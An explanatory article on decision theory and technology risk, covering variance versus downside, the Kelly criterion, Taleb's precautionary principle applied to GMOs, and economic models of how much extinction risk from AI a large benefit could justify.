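# Outcome variance and downside in technology risk: when is caution warranted?

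## What are a technology's downside and outcome variance?

A new kitchen appliance can go wrong in only a few ways. It may heat unevenly, break within a month or, very rarely, start a fire. The buyer returns it, the maker recalls the model, and most of the loss ends there. Some technologies have a much wider range of possible results. They could bring great abundance or harm from which nobody recovers, and the people who must decide whether to build them do not yet know which.

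People often call such technologies "high-variance" and treat the label as a reason for caution. They have long argued this way about nuclear power and genetic engineering, and more recently about artificial intelligence. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, suggests that the label treats several different properties as one, and that variance in the statistician's sense is a poor guide to how careful to be.

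### Averages, spreads and losses

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. If an appliance has a 90% chance of bringing its buyer a gain of 2 and a 10% chance of a loss of 8, its expected value is (0.9 × 2) − (0.1 × 8) = 1.

Outcome variance measures how widely the results spread around that average. It is the average of the squared distances from it, weighted by probability. For the appliance, the distances are 1 and −9, so the variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 81 = 9. Squaring removes the sign, so a result 9 better than the average adds as much to the variance as an equally likely result 9 worse. The downside covers only the bad results: how bad they can be, how likely they are, and whether anyone can undo them.

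Depending on the speaker, "risk" may mean something close to variance or only the downside. The quantitative senses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy include the probability of an unwanted event, and that probability multiplied by the event's severity, often a number of deaths. According to *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, professional risk analysts normally mean the product, for instance when they compare nuclear energy with fossil fuels. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, defines risk more broadly, to include both good and bad deviations from the expected, though a discussion paper from the Swiss engineering academy SATW observes that the usual concept covers only the bad ones.

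None of these measures reflects that a further gain may matter less than an equal loss. Expected utility can. It is calculated like expected value, but it averages how good each result is (its utility) instead of the raw amount. Utility is concave if each extra unit of welfare adds less utility than the one before. A person with concave utility is risk averse, which means they prefer a sure result to a gamble with the same expected value.

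The logarithm is a common choice of concave function. Someone with logarithmic utility and a welfare of 100 who faces an even chance of ending up at 50 or 150 values the gamble the same as a certain 86.6, although its expected value is 100. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight wrote that it is better for two men to lose one eye each than for one man to lose both, even though the number of eyes lost is the same.

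### Two gambles with the same variance

Suppose that present welfare is 100 and two technologies are available. Technology P has a 1% chance of adding 99 and a 99% chance of taking away 1. It resembles a research programme that usually fails with a small loss and very occasionally produces an enormous gain. Technology Q has a 99% chance of adding 1 and a 1% chance of taking away 99. Nearly everyone who tries Q will report a modest improvement.

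| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Likely result (99%) | −1 | +1 |
| Unlikely result (1%) | +99 | −99 |
| Expected value | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 99 | 99 |
| Loss of logarithmic utility | about 0.003 | about 0.036 |
| Sure payment worth making to avoid it | about 0.3 | about 3.6 |

P and Q have exactly the same expected value and variance, but they differ in expected utility. For P, the change in average logarithmic utility is 0.01 × ln(1.99) + 0.99 × ln(0.99), or about −0.003. For Q, it is 0.01 × ln(0.01) + 0.99 × ln(1.01), or about −0.036, a loss about twelve times as large. Multiplying the probability of a loss by its severity also fails to distinguish them, because P has a 99% chance of losing 1 and Q has a 1% chance of losing 99, so both products are 0.99.

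The factor of twelve depends on using the logarithm as the utility function, because it falls very steeply as welfare approaches zero. The square root of welfare is also concave but falls less steeply near zero, and with it Q is a little under five times as bad as P. Q is worse under both functions, but how much worse is open to argument.

The two gambles differ in skew, the lopsidedness of a spread. P has a long tail of good results and Q a long tail of bad ones. A policy of caution in proportion to variance would restrict P, which resembles much of ordinary science, as firmly as Q.

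### When one gamble really is riskier

A better measure of risk than variance need not depend on a particular utility function. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, compared four definitions of when one gamble is riskier than another with the same expected value: it equals the safer gamble plus random noise that averages zero, every risk-averse person likes it less, it has more probability in its tails, or it has higher variance. They proved that the first three definitions are equivalent to each other but not to the fourth.

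Their basic building block is the mean-preserving spread, which moves some probability from the middle of a distribution to both ends while leaving the average unchanged. For example, a technology might leave welfare at 90 or 110 with equal chances. Replacing the 110 with an equal chance of 100 or 120 keeps the average at 100 but spreads the outcomes further apart.

Anyone with concave utility objects to the added noise because they prefer a sure 110 to a coin toss between 100 and 120. Nothing else about the technology has changed, so the technology as a whole is worse for them. The same reasoning proves the general case, since the noise replaces each possible result of the original gamble with a gamble of equal expected value, and every such replacement makes a risk-averse person worse off.

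There is an exact test for whether one gamble is riskier than another. F(x) is the probability that the first gamble's result is x or lower, and G(x) is the same probability for the second. The second gamble is riskier if the area under G minus the area under F, measured from the worst result up to x, is never negative and is zero once x reaches the best result.

If we apply the test to P and Q, with P as the first gamble, the running total climbs to 0.98 by the time welfare reaches 99, drops to −0.98 at 101, and ends at zero. Because it changes sign, neither gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Rothschild and Stiglitz stress that their ordering is only partial, so it doesn't rank pairs like this one. Whenever the running total changes sign, some risk-averse people would prefer the first gamble and others the second.

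Risk aversion alone does not establish that Q is the one to worry about, because a risk-averse person with slightly odd preferences could prefer Q to P. For example, someone might value each unit of welfare equally up to 101 and place no value on any beyond that. This utility function is concave, and it gives Q an average score of exactly 100, the same as standing still. It gives P only 99.02, because P's huge prize counts as no more than 101.

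The missing property is what economists call prudence, a positive third derivative of the utility function. It means that the value of an extra unit of welfare rises faster and faster as a person becomes worse off. Everyone whose utility function has this property, such as a person with logarithmic utility, prefers P to Q. A person with quadratic utility, whose third derivative is zero, is indifferent between them.

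Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, tested 658 pupils aged 10 to 21 in four German schools for risk aversion and prudence. Each pupil chose repeatedly between a sure sum and an even-odds lottery, starting with a choice between 70 tokens and a lottery paying 0 or 140. The researchers then raised or lowered the sure sum to approach the amount at which the pupil was indifferent between the two. They used six such amounts per pupil to estimate the shape of the utility curve. On the whole, the pupils were both risk averse and prudent. More prudent pupils tended to behave in healthier ways, such as using their smartphones less obsessively, but risk aversion had no such link. Ebert and Wiesen, in *Testing for prudence and skewness seeking*, also observed prudence in the laboratory, and they describe it as aversion to downside risk.

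These lotteries are small, with stakes close to a week's pocket money in the German study. The results are some evidence that people commonly dislike Q, and that this dislike is distinct from a dislike of spread in general. They cannot show how a society ought to weigh a loss of nearly everything.

Rothschild and Stiglitz show that variance always ranks gambles correctly for a person with quadratic utility. It also works when the gambles differ only by a shift and a uniform stretch, like two models of the same appliance whose faults have the same pattern but cost different amounts. The outcomes of a technology that could bring abundance or permanent harm are not just a stretched version of an ordinary appliance's outcomes.

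### Known and unknown probabilities

We know the probabilities for P and Q, but we rarely know them for a new technology. Knight proposed reserving the word "risk" for when the chances can be measured and "uncertainty" for when they cannot. An insurer that covers many thousands of houses knows roughly how many will burn this year, so it can turn the danger into a fixed cost. This is generally impossible under uncertainty, because there are too few similar cases from which to estimate the chances.

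Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty matters less for a single decision than its fame suggests. Knight held that it makes no difference to conduct in an isolated case, because the person deciding expresses an estimate as so many successes in so many trials and treats it like any other odds. But he thought that hardly any sensible person regards a decision as wholly isolated, since gains and losses partly cancel over a lifetime. He made an exception for decisions that put a person's whole fortune or life at stake. After such a loss, there are no later gains to offset it, which is why a chance of ruin behaves differently from other losses in repeated bets.

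Uncertainty also comes in degrees. *Prometheus unbound*, a report on how to classify and manage risks, divides what a probability estimate leaves out into statistical uncertainty, genuine uncertainty and ignorance. Some decision rules don't use probabilities, while others, including expected utility, need at least a rough estimate of them. Under any of these rules, uncertainty about the odds is different from a wide spread of outcomes, since a casino game can have enormous variance even when its odds can be measured exactly.

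### Five properties behind the label

When people call a technology high-variance, they are usually worried about one or more of five things: how large the worst loss is, how probable it is, whether anyone can undo it, whether failures happen singly or affect everyone at once, and whether the good and bad results have the same cause. *Systemic Risks as Challenge for Policy Making in Risk Governance* (Klinke and Renn, 2006) describes a scheme from the German Advisory Council on Global Change that adds other criteria to damage and probability, such as geographic reach, persistence, reversibility, and the delay between cause and harm.

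Size and probability need separate treatment because different combinations of them can have the same product, as P and Q showed. Klinke and Renn accept the product for what they call normal risks, which have small catastrophic potential, reversible effects and good statistics. They sort other risks into classes with names from Greek myth. Nuclear energy, large chemical facilities and dams belong to the Sword of Damocles class, where a disaster would be very large but is extremely improbable. Certain uses of genetic engineering in farming and food belong to the Pythia class, because when Klinke and Renn wrote, nobody could estimate either the greatest possible damage or its probability.

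Reversibility is the extent to which a loss can be repaired, for example by replanting forests or cleaning polluted water. Two technologies might each carry a 1% chance of cutting welfare by 10 next year, but welfare would recover within the year after one failure and stay down permanently after the other. The variance of next year's results would be the same for both. Delay makes this problem worse, because a harm that stays hidden while the technology spreads may be widespread before anyone starts on a remedy.

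The spread of possible outcomes depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose a firm sells a million ovens, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault. If the faults arise separately, from bad solder in one oven and a cracked wire in another, the firm should expect about 100 of them, give or take 10 or so, and 200 is practically impossible. If the danger is instead a design flaw that either all the ovens have or none do, again with a 1 in 10,000 chance, the expected number of faults is still 100, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. Insurance and recalls work well for separate faults but badly for a common one.

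Independence is different from geographic reach, though people easily confuse the two. Cars are everywhere, but they mostly crash one or a few at a time. Klinke and Renn leave car accidents out of their classes, roughly because each accident does limited damage and the large number of victims comes from the number of cars. That choice is defensible for a scheme about catastrophes, but it leaves open whether the total toll is acceptable. Crashes would also no longer be independent if every car received the same faulty software update on the same night.

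Their scheme has no criterion for whether a technology's benefit and harm have the same source. Its closest question is about fairness, namely whether the people who benefit also bear the risks. The source of the harm matters because it determines what caution can achieve. If a chemical plant is dangerous because of a poisonous intermediate that never reaches customers, engineers may be able to substitute a less toxic one and sell the same product. A dam's danger can't be removed this way, because the stored water that drives the turbines is the same water that would flood the valley. Lowering the reservoir reduces both the power and the danger.

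The availability of a safer version that keeps most of the benefits also differs in kind from the other properties. A complete list of the technology's possible outcomes and their probabilities, covering all of society and all future time, would already reflect the size, likelihood, permanence and clustering of the losses, but not whether such a version is available.

A rough sorting of familiar technologies follows. The probability entries for dams, nuclear plants, chemical plants and engineered crops come from Klinke and Renn. All other entries are approximate and based on how each technology works.

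| Technology | Worst single loss | Its probability | Can anyone undo it? | Do failures strike together? | Do benefit and harm share a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen appliance | House fire | Very low per unit | Property yes, deaths no | Rarely, unless a model has a design flaw | Partly: heat does both, but a cut-out switch removes much of the danger |
| Car | Deaths in one crash | Low per trip, with good statistics | Deaths no | Rarely | Partly: speed |
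| Large dam | Flooded valley | Extremely low | Land largely, deaths no | Yes, for everyone downstream | Yes: stored water |
| Nuclear plant | Radioactive release over a region | Extremely low | Slowly and in part | Yes within the region, seldom across plants | Largely: fission yields both the heat and the radioactive products |
| Large chemical plant | Explosion or toxic cloud | Extremely low | In part | Yes, for those nearby | Often not |
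| Engineered crop (some uses) | Not established | Not established | Doubtful if it spreads unaided | Possibly, wherever it grows | Depends on the trait |

A technology's rating in one column does not determine its rating in the others. The chemical plant and the dam are in the same class for size and probability of harm, but they differ in whether engineers can remove the harm and keep the benefit. An engineered crop may turn out to be harmless, but it scores worse than a nuclear plant on how well anyone can predict its effects.

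Caution also has drawbacks, since a technology that nobody builds delivers none of its benefits. We therefore need to know which of these properties justifies giving up some benefit, and how much.

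## Why does a chance of ruin differ from a large loss?

Ruin differs from a large loss because it prevents later gains instead of delaying them. Suppose a society's wealth grows by 5% in a normal year. If a disaster destroys half of that wealth, recovery takes a little over 14 normal years. If it destroys 99%, recovery takes about 94 years. If it destroys everything, nothing is left to grow, so the society never recovers.

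In *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander bases an argument for caution on this difference. He considers science and technology very good bets. Some went badly, such as leaded petrol and the drug thalidomide, which caused birth defects, but society mostly recovered from them. He would therefore take such bets whenever they come up, as long as they risk much less than everything, but he thinks pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting 100%.

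### How much to bet on a favourable coin

Alexander imagines a gambler who starts with $1,000 and can bet any part of it, double or nothing, on one coin flip a day. The gambler guesses right 75% of the time, so each dollar bet returns $1.50 on average.

Staking everything on every flip gives the highest possible average. After five flips, that average is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 times the starting sum. It comes entirely from the 24% chance (0.75⁵) that the gambler wins all five flips and holds $32,000. In the other 76% of cases, the gambler ends with nothing.

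Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, worked out a different policy. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, was studying a gambler who receives the results of baseball games early over an unreliable private wire. He asked what fraction f of their wealth the gambler should stake each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run of flips of Alexander's coin, about three quarters will be wins, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth settles at

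g(f) = 0.75 ln(1 + f) + 0.25 ln(1 − f)

Kelly used logarithms because they turn repeated multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. The growth rate is highest where its slope is zero, which means 0.75/(1 + f) = 0.25/(1 − f). This gives f = 0.5, so the gambler should stake half. At that fraction, g is about 0.131, or growth of about 14% per flip. For any even-money bet, the best fraction is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, a rule known as the Kelly criterion.

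| Share of wealth staked | Growth of the average, per flip | Long-run growth, per flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 84% | 42% | about 0 |
| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | total loss at the first wrong guess |

A gambler who stakes more than about 84% each time will almost surely get poorer in the long run, even though every flip is favourable. The average keeps rising only because a few extremely lucky runs pull it up. Kelly showed that, in an endless game, a gambler who stakes the best fraction will with probability one eventually get ahead of anyone staking a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

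Alexander's lesson is looser than the formula. He advises against staking everything at once, even on a really good bet. He compares two worlds. In one, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well or badly. A handful of people probably die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the other, people try ten technologies like AI at the same odds. They survive only if all ten go well, a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

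### How small risks add up

Risks much smaller than the second world's even odds also accumulate over repeated trials. If each trial carries an independent probability p of ruin, the chance of surviving n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per trial, the chance of survival is 90% after 10 trials and 37% after 100. At 1 in 10,000 per trial, it is 99% after 100 trials and 37% after 10,000.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) base a policy rule on this accumulation in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They warn against excusing a risk of ruin as a one-off. If a tiny chance of ruin seems reasonable today, the same reasoning will make another one seem reasonable tomorrow, and a society that keeps accepting them will eventually be ruined with probability one. They conclude that we should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

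That conclusion holds only if the risk stays roughly constant. If the risk started at 1% and people learned enough from each trial to halve it for the next, the risks would never add up to more than 2%, leaving at least a 98% chance of surviving forever. Past survival alone is weak evidence of such learning. About 90% of people who face a 1% risk ten times will come through unharmed, and they may wrongly decide that there was no danger. Taleb and colleagues make the same point about Russian roulette, where one player's survival doesn't show that the game is safe.

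The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that every technology of some type is lethal, and a 99% chance that none is. Anyone who survives the first trial is then safe from the rest, so the chance of surviving 100 trials is 99% instead of 37%. Likewise, Alexander's 1 in 1,024 would become 1 in 2 if his ten technologies were all safe or all lethal for a common reason. A shared cause therefore improves the odds of surviving repeated chances of ruin, whereas a shared design flaw made the worst case much worse in the oven example.

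### Local harm and systemic ruin

Taleb and colleagues would apply their rule only when harm could spread through a whole system and end in irreversible ruin, such as human extinction. In those cases, they would forbid an action until its proponents had shown with near-certainty that it was safe. For other dangers, they recommend ordinary risk management, which weighs harms against benefits.

Taleb and colleagues separate the two kinds of case by asking how harm adds up. Heart attacks strike people more or less separately, so it is practically impossible for a single day to account for 99% of a year's total. Such totals have thin tails. Pandemics and financial crises have fat tails, meaning that the largest event can outweigh all the others together. Harm gets fat tails when the parts of a system depend on one another, because a failure in one place can set off failures elsewhere. Taleb and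 colleagues think analysts can often see whether a system is connected in this way even when they cannot put a probability on disaster. They consider this essential because by the time ruin shows up in the data, it is too late to prevent it.

They apply the test to nuclear power and to genetically modified organisms (GMOs), and nuclear power does better. An accident can do great harm, but researchers have studied the dangers extensively and the damage stays within a region, so a country considering a small amount of nuclear energy can weigh the costs and benefits. They would invoke their principle only if nuclear power expanded so far that its threats were no longer local. They also exempt vaccination because they see no systemic risk in it.

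"The Precautionary Principle" argues that GMOs fail its test for several reasons that reinforce one another. Modified plants can spread and cross with wild relatives, after which nobody can separate them again. By 2014 almost 90% of American maize and 94% of American soya was genetically modified, and maize goes into a large share of processed food. Farmers also grow single varieties over huge areas. Traditional breeders make gradual changes and test them locally for generations, so a harmful variety tends to die out before it spreads far. An engineered variety skips most of that testing and can cover a continent within a few years. The paper therefore calls for severe limits on GMOs. It rejects the reply that modified crops could prevent famine, and compares it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty.

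### What biologists and risk analysts answered

Many critics accepted the reasoning about ruin but denied that it applies to crops. The risk consultant David Ropeik found the logic sensible in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb's odd views on GMOs*. But he considered the case that GMOs could cause ruin largely speculation, supported by a few mostly suspect studies that do not predict anything on that scale. The statistician Andrew Gelman, however, described himself as generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective (Gelman, 2015).

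Plant scientists at the University of Georgia's Parrott Lab understood the fear to be that a modified crop would take over the world's fields, a new disease would destroy it, and humanity would starve. They answered that no crop variety has ever grown everywhere, because each has to suit the local temperature, day length and soil. Adapting a plant to even one region takes many more genes than anyone has seen move between plants. Few if any strains of plant disease can live everywhere either, and farmers can use chemicals to slow an outbreak while breeders develop resistant varieties. They added that if a plant that could take over the world's fields were possible, ordinary breeders could produce it too.

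Giovanni Tagliabue, a philosopher of the life sciences, rejects the category "GMO" in *Nassim Taleb's Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped "GMO" pseudo-category* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015). One type of maize tolerates a herbicide because scientists inserted a gene, while another tolerates a different herbicide because breeders induced random mutations with chemicals or radiation. Regulators call only the first a GMO, but Tagliabue sees no reason why it should threaten the planet if the second doesn't. He wants regulators to assess each new variety on its traits, whatever method produced it.

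The biologist Trevor Charles raised similar points in a review and asked for evidence at each step. In *Response to review by Trevor Charles*, Taleb and colleagues (2014) cited a report documenting the escape of modified plants and argued that those who release them bear the burden of proof. They also cited a US National Academy of Sciences ranking of breeding techniques by how likely they are to have unintended effects, but it only partly supports their case. Moving genes between distant species ranks near the top, but mutation breeding, which does not count as genetic engineering, ranks highest. One method of moving genes between close relatives ranks below conventional crossing of close relatives. Taleb and colleagues replied that the ranking concerns genetic effects, while they worry more about effects on whole organisms and ecosystems.

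Their more general defence is that probability arguments need no biological citations, just as a mathematician can analyse roulette without knowing carpentry. This holds for the theorem about repeated risks, but the premise that GMOs carry a risk of ruin needs biological evidence, because it depends on how far genes travel and what limits a plant's range. The biologists have the stronger argument on this point. However, evidence that modified plants escape from fields does not show that they could destroy the food supply.

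Taleb and colleagues' second argument is that ruin is an infinite harm. They measure harm by adding up the destruction over the whole time it lasts, so a harm that lasts forever is infinite. Multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite expected harm, which outweighs every finite gain. But this makes a one-in-a-trillion chance of ruin exactly as bad as an even chance. Benefits can last forever too, for instance if a technology prevents some other cause of extinction, and there is no meaningful way to subtract one infinity from another.

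In practice, the authors avoid these results by treating some risks as practically zero, noting that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. Whether caution is warranted then depends on which risks count as genuine, and assuming infinite harm does not help decide that. A writer for The NESS (2014), a sceptics' site, agreed that tolerance for risks to civilisation should be essentially zero, but said he would take a trillion-to-one chance.

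### Should a civilisation bet like Kelly's gambler?

The economist Paul Samuelson disputed for decades that the Kelly criterion is right for everyone. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, Samuelson (1971) attacked the belief that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth at each stage also nearly maximises expected utility over a long sequence. In general, this is true only for people whose utility is logarithmic. Several Astral Codex Ten readers made the same objection to Alexander. If each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, the gambler should stake everything on every flip and accept the 76% chance of losing it all.

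Even a very long series of good bets can end in a large loss. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson pointed out that an almost certain gain is still not certain, and that the unlikely loss would be very large. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly betting but calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct. He illustrates them with a simulation in which investors start with $1,000 and make 700 bets, each returning $1.14 per dollar on average. Over 1,000 runs, the Kelly bettor's median result was $17,269, but 13% of runs did not end ahead and the worst ended with $18. Investors who staked half as much had a lower median, $8,043, and a worst result of $145.

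Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He also described a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should stake the whole dollar every week on whatever has the highest expected return, because losing this week's dollar doesn't affect next week's. The case for holding money back depends on reinvestment, because a loss then leaves less money for later bets.

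Some defenders of the criterion make no assumption about utility. The physicist Ole Peters argues in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* that maximising expected logarithmic utility is mathematically the same as maximising how fast one gambler's wealth grows over time. Averaging over many imaginary gamblers hides this growth rate. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* provides some evidence that people respond to the difference. Participants in its experiment behaved roughly as if they had logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth, and nearly linear utility when gains and losses were added. This defence suits an investor with thousands of bets ahead better than a civilisation, which may face only a handful of gambles that could end it. Even for the investor, the log strategy may need a very large number of plays to pull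 ahead when the bets are risky, according to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*.

Logarithmic utility falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so the criterion treats ruin as infinitely bad and rules out any bet that risks it, whatever the prize. Alexander disagrees and says we should sometimes take such bets. He imagines that the first vaccination carried a minuscule chance of creating a pathogen that killed everyone, and he thinks a world that never tries to build AI would be "pretty depressing".

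Whether any gain can justify a risk of ruin depends on which concave utility function is used. Someone with welfare of 100 and square-root utility would accept a 1% risk of falling to zero in return for a 99% chance of rising to a little over 102. With logarithmic utility, no gain would be large enough to justify that risk. The mathematics of betting gives no reason to prefer one function to the other when the stake is humanity's survival.

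### Partial bets and single gambles

Kelly said his theory requires that a gambler be able to reinvest profits and vary the size of the stake. Some of Alexander's readers thought that technology meets the second requirement, and that his analogy therefore supports the opposite conclusion. They argued that research consists of many separate projects, so developers can build a little and expand if the results are good. One reader added that refusing a technology altogether is also an all-or-nothing bet.

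A small trial of a technology is a small bet for civilisation only if any failure stays small and somebody notices it before the next step. If a country builds one nuclear reactor and it melts down, most of the world is unharmed and engineers everywhere learn something. Alexander doubts that AI meets these conditions, because a faulty system might appear to work well until there were millions of copies. Another reader thought that gradual bets of any kind have become harder, because distant regions that once had fairly independent economies are now part of a single interconnected civilisation.

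If the stake can't be divided, the gambler can bet only everything or nothing. The Kelly criterion then always recommends betting nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a 1-in-2 chance of ruin from a 1-in-a-billion chance.

Alexander's argument also depends on there being ten such gambles. One reader objected that people who fear AI usually describe it as unique, which would make it a single gamble. At even odds, a single gamble leaves a 50% chance of survival, which is terrible but about 500 times better than the 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving ten. Alexander also assumed the even odds. Another reader put the chance that AI kills everyone at 1%, and ten technologies with that risk would leave about a 90% chance of survival.

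Taleb and colleagues are right that judging each gamble separately is a mistake if more will follow, but people can still accept some gambles if they set a limit on the total risk and divide it up. If they expected 100 independent gambles and wanted a 90% chance of surviving them all, they could accept a risk of about 1 in 950 each time. For a 99% chance, the limit would be about 1 in 10,000. The mathematics of ruin gives the limit for each gamble once people have chosen the total, but that choice depends on what they stand to gain.

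## How much risk of ruin can a very large benefit justify?

People already trade safety for wealth, for example when they take a dangerous job because it pays more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (working paper 2023, journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones extends this trade-off to the survival of humanity. He imagines an AI that makes everyone richer but might also kill everyone, and works out how long people should use it. He expects the benefit and the danger to come together, because an AI able to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten humanity.

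### A rule for when to stop

Each year of using the AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g and carries a probability d that humanity dies out. After T years, consumption has risen from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance of survival is e^(−dT). To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, so T measures how heavily people use the AI. If humanity survives, each person consumes c every year from then on.

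Let u(c) be the utility of a year of life at consumption c, with death counted as zero. The best T makes e^(−dT) × u(c) as large as possible. One more year of use adds about g × c × u′(c) to the utility of life afterwards, where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. It also puts the whole of that utility at risk, at an expected cost of d × u(c). People should go on until the gain no longer exceeds the cost, which happens when

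u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g/d

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the average American today. He starts from the common valuation of $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. He then divides that by consumption of about $40,000 a year. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the population because everybody shares both the growth and the danger.

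Suppose that g is 10% and d is 1%, so g/d is 10. People should then use the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. With logarithmic utility, the value of a year of life rises by 1 whenever the logarithm of consumption rises by 1, so a rise of 4 requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. For comparison, American output per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% a year, 55-fold growth takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A society with logarithmic utility would therefore accept a 33% chance of extinction.

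The Kelly criterion, which also uses logarithms, would forbid this gamble because it treats ruin as infinitely bad. Jones instead gives death a utility of zero and a year of life at present consumption a utility of 6. Extinction is then a very large but finite loss, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

The result changes greatly if utility is more concave. Economists often measure concavity with the coefficient of relative risk aversion. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar halves if the coefficient is 1 (logarithmic utility), falls to a quarter if it is 2, and falls to an eighth if it is 3.

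| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of use at d = 1% | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of use at d = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/d is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so nobody in the table should use the AI at all. The logarithmic society's choice is extremely sensitive to the yearly risk. At 1.5%, it would stop using the AI after less than seven years, at a total risk of about 10%, and above roughly 1.7% it would never start.

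Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up", and he chose 10% growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt, since American growth has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. His model therefore cannot be used to estimate how dangerous AI is. It does show that people who agree on every fact about a technology could still disagree about whether to accept a 4% or a 33% chance of extinction, because they differ over how much a very rich person gains from becoming richer.

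### Why infinite wealth is a limited prize

With a coefficient of 2, Jones's utility function is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, where present consumption is 1. A year of life scores 6 today, and would score 6.5 if consumption doubled and 6.9 if it rose tenfold. The score can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would improve life by only a sixth. If the alternative were to stay at today's living standards forever, the highest acceptable chance of extinction would therefore be 1 − 6/7, or about 14%.

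The alternative is probably better than that, since people would keep getting richer without AI. In a second model, Jones assumes that consumption would grow at 2% a year without AI, and that adopting AI carries a single, immediate risk of extinction. Ordinary growth halves the acceptable risk, to 7%, even if AI brings infinite consumption on the first day. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, likewise added growth without AI to the simple model and found that this weakens the case for accepting high risks.

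If AI raised growth to 10%, the acceptable risk in the second model would be 4.9%. Going from that growth rate to infinite wealth therefore raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points. With logarithmic utility, which has no upper limit, the model implies that any chance of extinction short of certainty is acceptable in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and notes that much of the economics literature uses coefficients above 1.

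Longer life is different, because an extra year of life adds a full year's utility however rich people already are. Jones supposes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. He also discounts future welfare by 1% a year. The value of future life then shrinks by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, which makes the future worth a third more. Even if nobody became richer, that gain would justify a 25% chance of extinction. With 10% growth added, the acceptable risk is 29% for a coefficient of 2 and 26.5% for a coefficient of 3.

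Caring more about the future makes both results more extreme. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate falls, because people would be risking an endless future for a limited benefit. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90% in one of Jones's examples, because every later generation would live longer too.

This last result depends heavily on his model's assumption that mortality without AI stays at 1% forever, as if no other research could ever lengthen life. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same thing a century later, AI's benefit would be only to bring it about a century sooner, while extinction would still eliminate the whole future. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on how much sooner AI would bring the benefit, and it needs a model of what happens while people wait.

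### The danger of waiting

Waiting exposes people to background risk, the danger that accumulates over time whether or not they adopt the new technology. Adopting it exposes them to transition risk, the danger of introducing it, which doesn't depend on how long the introduction takes. Some authors call these state risk and step risk. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that going more slowly spreads the same advance over more months, which adds background risk and leaves transition risk unchanged. Delay therefore reduces transition risk only if someone uses the extra time to make the technology safer to introduce.

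Suppose that background risk is m a year and that an attempt at the transition would fail with probability p, which falls as safety research advances. If people wait t years before the attempt, their chance of getting through both dangers is e^(−mt) × (1 − p). They should keep waiting as long as 1 − p, the chance of a successful transition, grows by a larger proportion each year than m. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) attributes this rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

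If safety research removes a fixed proportion r of the transition risk p each year, the best time to make the transition is when p has fallen to m/(m + r), where m is the yearly background risk of extinction. With a background risk of 0.1% and safety progress of 10% a year, this threshold is about 1%. If the transition risk started at 20%, it would be worth waiting about 30 years. Waiting forever is never best under this rule if the background risk is constant, because even a small constant yearly risk is certain to destroy humanity eventually.

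Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped establish the study of existential risk, applies similar reasoning to a different danger. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure diseases and reverse ageing. Writers who want to stop its development often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare it to risky surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, who might die on the operating table but will certainly die without treatment.

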